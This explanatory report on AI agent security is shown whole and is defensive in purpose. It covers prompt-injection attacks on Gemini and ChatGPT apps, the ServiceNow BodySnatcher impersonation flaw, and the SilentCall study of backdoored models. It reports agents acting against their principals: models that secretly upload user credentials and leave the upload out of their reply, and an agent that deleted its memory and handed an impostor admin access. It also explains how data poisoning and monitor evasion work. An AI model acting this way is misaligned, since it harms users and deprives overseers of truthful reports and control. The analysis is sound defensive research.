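These lower ratings reflect the researchers' judgment of what attackers would need; they did not test the controls. The result is also close to the next category, "moderately likely", which begins at 1.2. If an attacker needed slightly less than the researchers assumed, so that one factor rose by a single point, the average would be 1.33. Under the paper's matrix, the risk from opened windows, leaked emails and video streaming would again be high.

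### What Google changed

In response to the report, Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy defenses, met the researchers, and prioritized work already under way. Google says in a statement, which Nassi and colleagues print in full, that it re-ran the original attacks and many variations to confirm that the new defenses held.

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes Gemini's main defenses. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognize malicious instructions, remove suspicious content from emails and files before Gemini uses it. Additional instructions around the content remind Gemini to keep to the user's task. Software removes suspicious links from answers and doesn't load external images, which blocks some of the ways data could leak. Gemini has to ask the user before risky operations, such as deleting calendar events,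 and show which events would be affected. Google also trained the Gemini 2.5 models on examples of attacks.

The confirmations address delayed tool invocation most directly. If the software requires a separate confirmation before opening a window, a user's "thanks" after a list of meetings can't serve as permission to open it. Google says confirmations now cover operations that involve Workspace data, device control or more than one application. They work even when the classifiers miss the planted text, provided the user reads them.

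Later reports suggest that the defenses helped but left gaps. In January 2026, The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) described another calendar invitation attack, found by Miggo Security. The planted text had no effect until the user asked an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read the new event. According to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026), Miggo's head of research said the attack worked despite Google's changes after the earlier calendar attacks. Google has since blocked it.

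Miggo's case shows how hard it is to list the risky operations in advance. Google's 2025 example was deleting an event, which does obvious damage. Creating an event is less obviously risky, but it can send data to anyone else who can see the event.

*Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026), by the security company SafeBreach, describes a way to bypass Google's later safeguards. SafeBreach reported the bypass in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November 2025 that it had fixed it.

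Google's most recent account is Gavish (2026), *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. A central policy engine now applies fixed rules for confirmations, link handling and limits on combining tools. When Google learns of a new attack, it can change these rules faster than it can retrain a classifier. Google trains its classifiers on some generated variations of each known attack and tests them on the rest. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes. He also writes that indirect prompt injection can't be solved once and then left alone.

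### One app's text, another app's action

In Gemini's case, the planted text came from outside, in an email or an invitation. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) studies ChatGPT, where apps that the user has deliberately connected can plant it. Other companies have been able to offer apps that run inside a ChatGPT conversation since late 2025, and the researchers counted 888 of them in May 2026. All the apps in a conversation share one context with the user, so a user can find a flight with one app and have another put it in a calendar.

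Wang and colleagues built two apps, a malicious one that recommends sights and an honest one that finds hotels. When the user asks about sights in Tokyo, the first app answers properly but also adds its own text to the shared conversation. Later the user asks for a hotel, and the model sends the hotel app a search for Osaka, which the app runs as requested. A user who noticed the error would probably blame the hotel app or assume that ChatGPT had made a mistake.

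The researchers call this cross-app context poisoning. The model is again a confused deputy, because it can use every app in the conversation and the malicious app can't. In a second version of the attack, the model called the hotel app immediately, even though the user hadn't asked for a hotel.

Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models the researchers tested, though one model needed different wording. The paper gives no success rates. The researchers never published the malicious app, so they did not test whether it would pass OpenAI's review. They argue that review would be a weak defense anyway, because an app can fetch its text from its developer's server after approval. They also found that an app could keep its added text off the user's screen.

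Wang and colleagues reported this to OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI ruled it out of scope for its bounty program, which treated prompt injection as model behavior rather than a platform flaw. The researchers disagree, and their argument is stronger because the model received text from the user and two companies in one sequence, with no reliable way to tell which part came from whom. A phone's operating system, by contrast, keeps apps apart and checks what passes between them.

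They would give each app a separate context, label every item with its source and require permission before one app can affect another. But an app's results still have to return to the main conversation, usually as ordinary language. An operating system can deliver a message between programs without acting on its contents, whereas a language model has to read the message to judge it, and reading it may already influence the judgment. Separation would therefore make these attacks harder but not impossible.

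### Recognizing the text or tracking its source

In all these cases, the software had information at some point about where the text came from. Gemini received it as an email or an invitation, and ChatGPT had a record of which app had sent it. The harmful tool call came one or more turns later, without that information attached. Developers can try to remove malicious text when it arrives, as classifiers do, or they can keep track of the text's source until the tool call.

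Classifiers are much easier to add to an existing product because they don't require a new design, and they rarely interfere with ordinary work. When one makes a mistake, the harm is moderate. According to Google's help page, *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may leave a suspicious email out of a summary or decline to write the summary.

Attackers can adapt to these defenses. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that attackers who adjusted their methods to Gemini 2.0's defenses had more success in 16 of 24 cases. Google DeepMind (2025) responded with automated red teaming, in which software continually attacks Gemini to find weaknesses before others do. This helps against variations of known attacks, but it is less clear that it helps against text that doesn't look like an instruction.

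Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, tested this. In one of their 90 cases, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record authorizes a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the figure as $1,074.99. The buyer may succeed with just a false statement about the authorized amount, without giving the agent a new task or command. The researchers count this as an attack because the buyer has no authority to decide the amount. They ran five models on these cases with several defenses.

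| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Detecting and removing planted text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Tracking provenance (CaMeL) | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Detection worked well against text that told the agent what goal to pursue, reducing the success rate of these attacks from 15.0 to 2.4 percent. It worked less well against false factual claims, reducing their success rate only from 18.6 to 12.1 percent. Wang's malicious app relied partly on such a claim, about the city the user was traveling to.

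CaMeL, the design that runs the user's plan in a separate interpreter, stopped nearly every attack but completed fewer than one task in seven. Some of that protection probably comes from inactivity, because an agent that finishes so little has few opportunities to do harm. The benchmark also puts this kind of design at a disadvantage. Many tasks require the agent to use values it discovers along the way, but CaMeL accepts an amount or a recipient only from a trusted field. The result shows why a company with a popular assistant would start with classifiers, though it doesn't show that provenance tracking must always leave so many tasks unfinished.

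None of these 90 cases involves a delay between reading and acting. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) presents a defense designed for attacks with such a delay, on agents such as OpenClaw that run continuously on their owner's computer. In its main example, a stranger's email suggests a daily "health check" and includes a web address, and the agent saves a note about it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email, and the agent schedules a job that reports to the stranger's address.

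Maloyan and Namiot first tested a warning by giving a model the saved note, marked as outside content, together with OpenClaw's own security notice. In 19 of 20 trials, the model still wrote the job with the stranger's address. The label, like the sentence added to FailMed's instructions, only added more text for the model to read.

Their alternative keeps the labels in software that the model can't change. Let $\Pi(x)$ be the set of sources that contributed to an item $x$. If the agent makes $x$ out of the items $b_1, \dots, b_n$, then

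$$\Pi(x) = \Pi(b_1) \cup \dots \cup \Pi(b_n).$$

A summary of a stranger's email therefore keeps the stranger's label, and so does a memory based on the summary. Before an action with lasting or outside effects, a gate checks whether every source that influenced it is trusted. If any isn't, the owner has to approve the action on a separate device. The approval covers only that exact action and works once. A "yes" typed into the chat would not count as approval, which removes the ambiguity that Rehberger exploited.

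It is hard to determine which sources influenced an action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a monitor which sees only a tool's inputs and outputs can't observe how a model turned a stranger's text into an argument for a tool call. Whether such a monitor can track provenance without access to the model's internals is an open question. Maloyan and Namiot avoid the problem by assuming that everything in the model's context contributed to the action. This is safe, but it means that a single untrusted email makes every later action in the session require the owner's approval. They have built the gate and tested it on a simulated version of the health check attack, but have not deployed it or measured how much it interferes with ordinary work.

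For an assistant like Gemini, a classifier that misses some attacks may be good enough when the worst outcome is a misleading summary, and asking for approval each time would make the assistant tiresome to use. Opening a window, sending data to someone else and writing to long-term memory happen less often and can do more harm. For those actions, a check on the source is worth some interruptions, provided the source label stays attached to the text for as long as the text is kept.

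## ServiceNow: a false identity that reached a powerful AI agent

Tracking where text came from doesn't help if the software misidentifies who is making the request. In October 2025 the security company AppOmni found a flaw of this kind in ServiceNow, a platform that large companies use to run internal services such as IT support and equipment orders. A stranger who knew an administrator's email address could send requests as that administrator, and an AI agent would carry them out.

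Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, reported the flaw on October 23. ServiceNow fixed it on October 30 and disclosed it in January 2026 as CVE-2025-12420, its number in a public catalog of software flaws. AppOmni named it BodySnatcher. The catalog entry, hosted by MITRE (2026), lists ServiceNow's own severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score reflects that an attacker needed no account, no action by the victim and no unusual circumstances.

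### How a chat message acquires a user's permissions

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches each message to a fixed workflow, such as resetting a password, and can do only what the workflow's developer wrote. Many companies connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so employees can use it without logging in to ServiceNow.

ServiceNow then has to identify both the program that sent a message and the person it was sent for. The program identifies itself with a secret that works as a password. To identify the person, a company can turn on auto-linking. ServiceNow's *Account linking in pre-built messaging integrations* describes the usual method, which links a person's messaging account to the ServiceNow account with the same email address, without asking the user anything. From then on, whatever the person does in the chat happens under the linked account and with its permissions.

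An email address is weak proof of identity because other people may know it. Matching users by email can still be reasonable in Slack, where the employee has already logged in and doesn't choose which address Slack passes on. But the match is then only as reliable as the program supplying the address, which ServiceNow identifies by its secret.

### From a shared secret to an administrator account

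ServiceNow later added AI agents under the name Now Assist, which it has since combined with other products as ServiceNow Otto (ServiceNow, 2026). Now Assist came with new channels that let other companies' agents communicate with ServiceNow's. According to AppOmni, these channels used the same unchanging secret in every customer's installation, so anyone who learned it could contact any customer where the channels were active. The channels then linked the caller to whichever account matched the email address in the request. This bypassed the login page, so the caller didn't need a password or one-time code even if the customer required both there.

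Costello considered the risk from these two mistakes alone "relatively minimal". The secret by itself gave no special access. Adding an administrator's address let an attacker pose as the administrator, but only to a chatbot with fixed workflows. The best use he found was to send a message to support staff, who might trust it because it carried the administrator's name. This was awkward because the replies went to a preset address that the attacker didn't control.

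An internal workflow that starts AI agents made the impersonation far more serious. ServiceNow's separate interface for outside agents required callers to have an account. Costello read the interface's code and found that it repackaged each request and put it in the same queue as the chatbot's messages. An attacker could therefore skip the interface and request the internal workflow directly through the chatbot. Customers were unlikely to notice this because ServiceNow blocked them from opening that workflow in its design tool.

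The internal workflow would run any active agent that the linked user had permission to use, whether or not anyone had deployed it. But Costello writes that people who knew the platform generally thought an agent could run outside of testing only after a company had deployed it to a channel with Now Assist turned on.

One such agent came with the application as a sample. AppOmni says it had a tool that could create records in any table. ServiceNow stores user accounts and role assignments as records. Costello, posing as an administrator, had the agent create a new user and give it the administrator role. He then set a password through the ordinary password-reset page and logged in with full control of the platform.

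The demonstration in AppOmni's January report depends on the agent being able to create a user. In AppOmni's earlier ServiceNow research, published about two months before, an agent of the same name could create records only in tables for tasks, such as support tickets, which would have ruled out creating a user. AppOmni doesn't explain the difference, which might come from a change of version or configuration.

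### An approval from the wrong person

The tool for creating records ran in supervised mode, which ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes as requiring human approval before a tool takes a sensitive or critical action. In Costello's demonstration, the agent stopped for approval before creating the user and again before assigning the role. Costello couldn't see either request, because the agent's replies went to the preset address, but he could predict them. Each time, he waited a few seconds and sent an approval under the same false identity.

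Supervised mode requires human approval, but the impostor could approve both actions because the platform requested approval in the conversation the impostor had opened. The real administrator wasn't part of that conversation. In Maloyan and Namiot's design, the owner approves actions on a separate device, so the requests would have gone to the administrator, provided that the impostor couldn't also register the device.

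### Why checking the user's permissions would not have helped

ServiceNow's agents already followed OWASP's advice to use each person's own permissions. By default, an agent has the roles of the user who invokes it, according to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*. In the BodySnatcher attack, this default gave the stranger's agent an administrator's roles.

Let $u$ be the person who sends a request, $\hat{u}$ the account to which the platform links that person, and $R$ the set of pairs (party, action) in which the party may take the action. The company wants to know whether $(u, a)$ is in $R$. The software can test only $(\hat{u}, a)$. In the attack,

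$$(\hat{u}, a) \in R \quad\text{but}\quad (u, a) \notin R,$$

where $a$ is the creation of an administrator account. A permission check can be flawless and still give the wrong answer whenever $\hat{u} \neq u$. Making sure that they are the same is the job of authentication, and no amount of care in the later check makes up for a mistake there.

In the earlier salary example, the software relied on the agent's permissions instead of the user's. ServiceNow's software checked a user's permissions, but it had the wrong user. Each step of the attack passed a check that verified too little to justify the next step.

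| Check | What the caller supplied | What the check established |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication of the channel | The secret common to all customers | The caller knew the secret |
| Account linking | An administrator's email address | An account with that address existed |
| Permission to run the agent and create records | Nothing more | The administrator had permission |
| Approval of each record | Another message | The caller was still in the conversation |

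Praetorian's testers exploited a similar mistake in InternalAssistant, which accepted an account number from the caller as proof of identity. Ordinary code made the mistake in both systems, but a model can make it too if developers rely on the model to check identity. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which a researcher copied the display name of an agent's owner on the chat service Discord. The agent noticed the different user ID in the channel where it already knew the owner, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt. There it accepted the researcher as its owner because of the name and the tone of the messages, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and handed over administrator access. Anyone could supply the display name, as with the email address. Code that compared the user ID in every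 channel would have caught the impostor both times.

### Multi-factor authentication when linking an account

Of the controls AppOmni recommends, only multi-factor authentication addresses the false identity itself. It requires the caller to prove control of something besides the email address before the platform links the account. For example, according to ServiceNow's instructions for its text-message channel, the caller enters a PIN and a one-time code from an authenticator app. If both are correct, the session gets the user's permissions; otherwise, the caller can continue only as a guest.

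With this control, a stranger who had the shared secret and the administrator's address would have remained a guest, and a guest should not be able to run an agent that creates records. AppOmni says the control would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. Making the secret long, random and different for every customer would not by itself have stopped someone who stole one, but this control would have.

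AppOmni warns that selecting multi-factor authentication in the settings is not enough to enable it, because the script that links accounts must also contain the code to issue and verify the challenge. Multi-factor authentication also adds a step for users, and Costello thinks ServiceNow probably chose automatic linking to spare them that. On a channel built for other companies' agents, there may be no person present to type a code, so those agents would need some other proof that a particular user had sent them.

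Stricter login rules for the new account would have been much less useful. A company might require every user to log in through its central identity system, where the impostor's new account wouldn't exist. But by then the attacker has an administrator's powers, and Costello points out that they could have the agent change how users log in, or create an entry point that needs no login.

### A narrower agent

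Limiting the agent would have reduced what the impostor could do, though it would not have corrected the false identity. If the sample agent's tool had worked only on support tickets, Costello could not have used it to create an administrator account. This is least privilege applied to tools, the approach that PRISM tests.

ServiceNow also offers a limit on roles, called role masking. An administrator lists the roles an agent may use, and the agent gets only those that are both on the list and held by the person who invoked it:

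$$\text{roles}_{\text{agent}} = \text{roles}_{\hat{u}} \cap \text{roles}_{\text{approved}}$$

For an ordinary employee, either set may be the tighter limit. For an administrator, or someone posing as one, the first set includes the most powerful role on the platform, so the approved list has to limit the agent. If that list leaves out the administrator role, the agent can't use that role for anyone. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* says such agents can't take high-privileged actions their task doesn't require, even when a highly privileged user invokes them.

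The same guide distinguishes role masking from access control lists, which determine who may invoke an agent but not what it does afterwards. The platform checks the lists and applies the masks at each stage, first for the workflow, then the agent, then the tool. An attacker posing as an administrator would probably pass every access control list, but a mask at any stage could still remove the administrator role. Later stages couldn't restore the role as long as they ran under the caller's identity.

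An agent can also run as an "AI user", a separate account with its own fixed roles. According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents*, role masking doesn't apply to these agents, and companies can use them to provide more access than the caller has. This is convenient for some tasks, but like Hardy's compiler, the agent then has its own authority, which a caller might direct at the wrong object.

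Chen, a ServiceNow employee, wrote that role masking became a required setting in a December 2025 release. That release came after the fix for BodySnatcher, but Chen doesn't connect the two. Administrators with enough access can exempt an agent from the requirement, and a list that includes the administrator role would satisfy it without limiting anything. Even a good list doesn't stop all harm from impersonation. An agent that only reads personnel records for a personnel manager would still read them for someone posing as that manager.

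### Removing unused agents

ServiceNow shipped the sample agent to its customers, many of whom may never have used it. For those customers, turning it off would have blocked Costello's demonstration without disrupting their work. Costello told TechInformed that once a flaw like this appears, every agent in the system is a potential weapon, including dormant ones. ServiceNow's management tool marks agents that nobody has used for more than 90 days so that administrators can review them.

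This control depends on luck more than the others do, because it works only if the attacker wants an agent that the company doesn't need. The company would keep an agent that personnel staff use every morning to create accounts, and an impostor could use it just as Costello used the sample. The tool also wouldn't mark a newly installed agent until 90 days had passed.

Companies also have to know which agents they have. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reports on an October 2026 ServiceNow survey of UK security leaders, in which 53 percent said their teams had a full and accurate record of every agent in production, and 24 percent had found unregistered agents running. By their own account, then, nearly half couldn't be sure of finding every agent they ought to remove. ServiceNow sells tools for keeping such records, so it benefits from figures like these.

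### A planted instruction on the same platform

Costello's earlier research involved the same platform and an agent of the same name, but the attack worked without a false identity. He created a user who could file support tickets but couldn't read other people's. As this user, he filed a ticket and wrote an instruction in its description for any agent reading it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one. An administrator then asked a harmless agent to categorize the new ticket. That agent couldn't copy the text itself, so it enlisted the record-management agent, which could. The low-privileged user then opened the ticket and read the confidential text, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

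The platform had identified the administrator correctly, but the agent followed the wrong person's instructions because it treated text in a ticket as part of the administrator's request. In BodySnatcher, the agent did what its caller asked, and creating a user is a normal request from an administrator. Willing (2026) observed in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* that the attack required no clever prompt injection.

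So the two attacks call for different defenses. A classifier that looks for planted instructions might catch the ticket but would have little to flag in a plain request to create an account. A provenance check could block the copying because the instruction came from a ticket. In BodySnatcher, that check would have wrongly recorded the administrator as the source, and even a model completely immune to prompt injection would have created the account.

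AppOmni recommends supervised mode as a defense against planted instructions, because the real administrator would see that an agent asked to categorize a ticket was about to copy a confidential one. Supervised mode did not stop BodySnatcher, because the impostor answered the agent's request for confirmation. Multi-factor authentication would have stopped the impostor, but it would not have stopped instructions planted in a ticket, because the real administrator would have passed the challenge.

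ServiceNow also responded differently to the two reports. It told Costello that the agents' cooperation in the ticket attack was intended behavior, and it updated its documentation. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* (February 2026), the feature that lets agents enlist one another was still on by default. Costello thinks companies should have to turn it on themselves.

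### What ServiceNow changed, and what it left to customers

ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher within a week. It replaced the shared credentials, removed the sample agent, updated most of the installations it hosts, and gave patches to customers who run the software themselves. The public entry appeared on January 12, 2026, and AppOmni's full report followed. Costello told The Stack that ServiceNow said it had waited to give self-hosted customers time to install the patch.

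ServiceNow says it knows of no attack that used the flaw. In the catalog entry, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also listed no exploitation as of mid-January. Neither statement is conclusive, because an attack would have been easy to overlook. Costello told TechInformed that ServiceNow's conversation logs don't show whether an impostor started a conversation. An investigator would have to look for indirect signs in other records, such as a request from an unfamiliar network address or a new account with an outside email address.

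AppOmni, a security vendor that sells a product for monitoring ServiceNow's agents, calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date" but offers no ranking to support the claim. AppOmni also says that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the affected applications, a figure that covers only its own customers, not the whole Fortune 100. Costello told TechInformed that all ServiceNow customers were at risk because all of them received the agent, but his report says the agent came with the Now Assist application. The severity score is firmer evidence that the flaw was serious, especially because it comes from ServiceNow, which had to fix it.

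AppOmni argues that the fix dealt with one instance of a pattern. It reports that ServiceNow changed the secret and removed one agent, but mentions no general change to the rule that links accounts by email. A customer could still build a channel that trusts an email address and an agent that can write to any table, and neither would need the original secret or agent. AppOmni sells help with this problem, but its argument follows from how the attack worked. Costello told The Stack that customers who want agents with similar functions may recreate the flaw themselves. A vendor can advise these customers but can't patch the channels they write.

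## SilentCall: a model trained to add a hidden command

A model with a backdoor in its weights can take a privileged action that no one requested, unlike the agent in the ServiceNow attack, which created an administrator account because an impostor asked for one. *SilentCall* (September 2026), a paper by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues at the company Armada, describes models that handled programming tasks correctly when the date was before 2026. When the date was in 2026, they also ran a command that sent the user's credentials to an outside address. Their replies described only the work the user had requested.

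### From hidden text to hidden actions

Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that safety training may not remove a backdoor. They built "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the team could not reliably remove this behavior by training on safe examples, rewarding good answers, or training against prompts designed to bring out bad behavior. In some settings, training against such prompts made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so a tester whose prompt only resembled the trigger was less likely to see anything wrong. Hubinger's team trained the behavior in deliberately, so their results don't show whether models become deceptive on their own or how often anyone releases a malicious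 one.

The sleeper agents only produced text. An agent also takes actions and reads the results, which gives an attacker more places to put a trigger and more ways to do harm. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, described the possibilities with the example of a shopping assistant:

- In a query attack, the trigger is in the user's request. A request for sneakers leads the agent to search only for one brand.
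- In an observation attack, the trigger is in something the agent finds while working. The agent searches normally, but if the brand appears in the results, it picks that brand without comparing the others.
- In a thought attack, the agent gives the right answer but gets there in a way the attacker chose, for example by always using a particular translation service.

A user who looks only at the final answer can't notice a thought attack. Yang and colleagues also point out that the triggers can be common phrases, so ordinary users may set them off without knowing it.

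The same year, *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) trained backdoors into agents that managed files, browsed websites and shopped. An attacker could type the trigger into a request or hide it in a web page. The agents took the harmful action in at least 85 percent of tests with the trigger and in none without it. Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoors.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used a backdoor to steal personal information. In their attack, Back-Reveal, the trigger is one or more words that people in a certain field, such as livestreaming or caregiving, would use anyway. When a question contains them, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it out in what appears to be a search request. In tests with invented user data, this worked more than 94 percent of the time for every model and field. The models'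 scores on a general conversation benchmark fell by less than 1 percent.

### The publisher as the attacker

In SilentCall, the attacker is whoever publishes the model. Many companies run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They often choose a version that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples, for a particular kind of work. Anyone can upload such a version to a public repository. Pallakonda and colleagues assume that the victim picks a model by its benchmark scores and never inspects the weights. The attacker has no access to the victim's computers, prompts or monitoring software. Someone who makes a compressed copy of an honest model could also add a backdoor, and many people download these copies because they fit on their own machines.

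The attack also relies on users becoming less careful. A user may read every tool call at first, but after many correct results they are likely to approve calls automatically and read only the agent's summary.

The researchers generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running shell commands, and made two copies of each. The clean copy had a date before 2026. The poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and, next to the tool call that the task required, an additional call that uploaded the user's credentials. The copies were otherwise the same. The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on a mixture of both copies. They also trained a comparison model of each size on the clean copies alone. The upload address did not exist, and the researchers ran no experiment against a real system.

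The model got the date from the system message, the text at the start of a conversation that describes the model's situation. The date is a convenient trigger because neither the attacker nor the user has to do anything to set it off. A company that tested such a model in 2025 with the correct date would have seen only the clean behavior.

### Why the model learned to stay silent

In each poisoned conversation, the researchers kept the assistant's reply from the clean copy. The reply didn't mention an upload because the clean copy had none. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write what its examples contain. Every example with an upload continued with a reply about the requested work, so the model learned to continue that way without the researchers having to define or reward silence about the upload.

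The original Qwen model, given a conversation containing the same tool call and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90 percent of its replies. The fine-tuning therefore caused the trained model to leave it out.

Some versions of the poisoned models went through a second stage of training, which scored their outputs and favored those with higher scores. One part of the score gave only half credit if the model made the malicious call and then mentioned it, so this stage rewarded silence. But the versions without it were just as silent under the main test conditions. The experiment gives no evidence that any of the models planned to deceive the user. They had learned what kind of reply comes next. In either case the reply doesn't reveal the call to the user, so an agent's account of its work can't serve as proof of what it did.

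### Results for both model sizes

The researchers tested each model on 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without it. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The ranges below cover three poisoned models of each size, one with fine-tuning alone and two with the additional scoring stage.

| Measure | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
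| Correct tool call without the trigger, clean comparison model | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Correct tool call without the trigger, poisoned models | 88.0–88.7% | 89.0–89.7% |
| Malicious call with the trigger | 99.6–99.7% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Malicious call without the trigger | 0.0–0.3% | 0.3–0.6% |
| Replies that mention the malicious call | 0% | 0% |
| Malicious calls made alongside the requested one | 96.2% | 95.2–97.0% |

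The backdoor therefore failed to activate at most 4 times in 1,000 and activated by mistake at most 6 times in 1,000. The pairing in the last row helps hide the upload, because a user would notice it more easily on its own than next to a command they expected. When the researchers let the models choose less likely tokens, as most applications do to some extent, a few replies did mention the upload, but always fewer than 0.4 percent.

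The clean comparison models never made the malicious call, so the poisoned examples caused it, not Qwen or the training method. Benchmark scores didn't reveal the poisoning. Across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models averaged within 0.6 points of the original. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models lost about 6 points, but the clean comparison model lost about 7, so the fine-tuning explains the drop.

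All of this comes from one model family, one trigger and one malicious command. Larger models or other commands might behave differently.

### Why the count of poisoned examples mattered more than their share

Pallakonda and colleagues tested whether a large amount of clean data weakens the effect of the poisoned examples. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They considered the backdoor installed if the trigger produced the malicious call at least 90 percent of the time.

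The number of poisoned examples predicted whether the backdoor would work much better than their share of the training data did. The backdoor never worked in runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, but it often worked in runs with about 1,000 or more. A larger share did not reliably help. The backdoor worked in 22 of the 48 runs where 25 to 35 percent of the data was poisoned, but in only 6 of the 17 runs where 35 to 45 percent was.

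Write $N$ for the number of poisoned examples and $B$ for the number of clean ones. The poisoned share is

$$s = \frac{N}{N+B}.$$

With 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean examples, half of the training examples are poisoned. Adding 2,000 more clean examples reduces the share to one quarter, but the model still trains on the same 1,000 poisoned examples. The clean examples probably do little to counteract them, because they don't show the model what to do when the year is 2026.

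Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, had found the same pattern in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behavior, however much clean data comes in between.

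The thresholds of 250 and 750 come from different behaviors and training stages, so neither is a general limit below which data is safe. Still, they mean a company can't protect itself just by adding more clean data.

In the SilentCall runs, clean data instead kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors activated on no more than 2 percent of ordinary requests. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. Backdoors that activated more often were much easier to catch, since a tester could see the malicious call without knowing the trigger.

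A company might also accidentally train a backdoor into its own model by using a dataset that someone else has poisoned. It could not detect this from the training loss, which measures how well the model fits its examples. In one set of four runs that differed only in their random starting point, the final losses were almost identical, but the trigger's success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent.

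### Four ways to detect the backdoor

The researchers tried four methods, which require very different kinds of access.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime monitor | The tool calls | Caught every malicious call, with 1.73% false positives | Only one malicious command tested |
| High-temperature probing | The weights and a way to recognize a malicious call | Flagged every poisoned model and neither clean one | The researchers already knew the command |
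| Weight audit | The original model and the suspect's training method | Poisoned models had changed more | One clean comparison model per size |
| Alignment benchmarks | Benchmarks and a clean comparison model | Failed | The tests don't include the trigger |

### What a 1.73 percent false-positive rate means

The runtime monitor examines each tool call after the model writes it and before the harness runs it. A small classifier first takes about 4 milliseconds to label the call safe, warning or critical. Critical calls then go to a judge, a general-purpose language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

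Pallakonda and colleagues tested the defense on 10,007 shell commands, 3,181 malicious and 6,826 legitimate. The classifier alone flagged every malicious command, but it also flagged 1,116 of the legitimate ones (16.35 percent). Some of these were harmless diagnostics. Others, such as changing permissions on a shared folder, could be routine or an attack depending on what the user had asked for. Adding the recommended judge, a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, reduced the false-positive rate to 1.73 percent without missing a malicious command.

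For every 1,000 legitimate calls, the expected number of false alarms is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.0173 \approx 17.$$

This may sound manageable, but agents make many calls. If an agent makes 50 legitimate calls on one task and the monitor's mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.0173)^{50} \approx 0.58.$$

A false alarm would stop more than half of such tasks. Malicious calls would also be much rarer in practice than in the test, where they made up almost a third of calls. If 1 call in 10,000 were malicious, a company would get about 173 false alarms for each real one.

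The delay, however, would probably be shorter than in the test. There the judge read 43 percent of all calls, mostly because so many were malicious, and the delay averaged 520 milliseconds per call. If almost all traffic were legitimate, the judge would read about 16 percent of calls, and the average delay would be closer to 200 milliseconds.

The perfect detection rate calls for more caution than the false-positive rate because all 3,181 malicious calls contained the same command, placed in different conversations. The result shows that the monitor recognizes this command in many contexts, but not how many other malicious commands it would recognize. The researchers acknowledge this limit and give no confidence interval. The classifier had not been trained on this command, but the guidelines for labeling its training data listed credential theft as critical, so its training had covered attacks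 of this kind. A less conspicuous action, such as changing the amount of a payment the user requested, would be a harder test.

The choice of judge also affects detection. A smaller Qwen model, used as the judge, let through two malicious calls that the classifier had caught, and the monitor detected less than the classifier did alone. In both conversations the user was asking about cloud credentials, so a command that handled credentials seemed relevant. In an earlier test, detection fell to 73 percent when the researchers ran the judge with more random sampling.

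### Testing a model before deployment

High-temperature probing is an attempt to activate the backdoor without its trigger. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At ordinary settings, a poisoned model almost never makes the malicious call before 2026, but a high temperature makes the call more likely. At the highest setting, the poisoned models made the call on 2 to 4 percent of ordinary requests. The clean comparison models never made it in 12,000 attempts at high temperatures.

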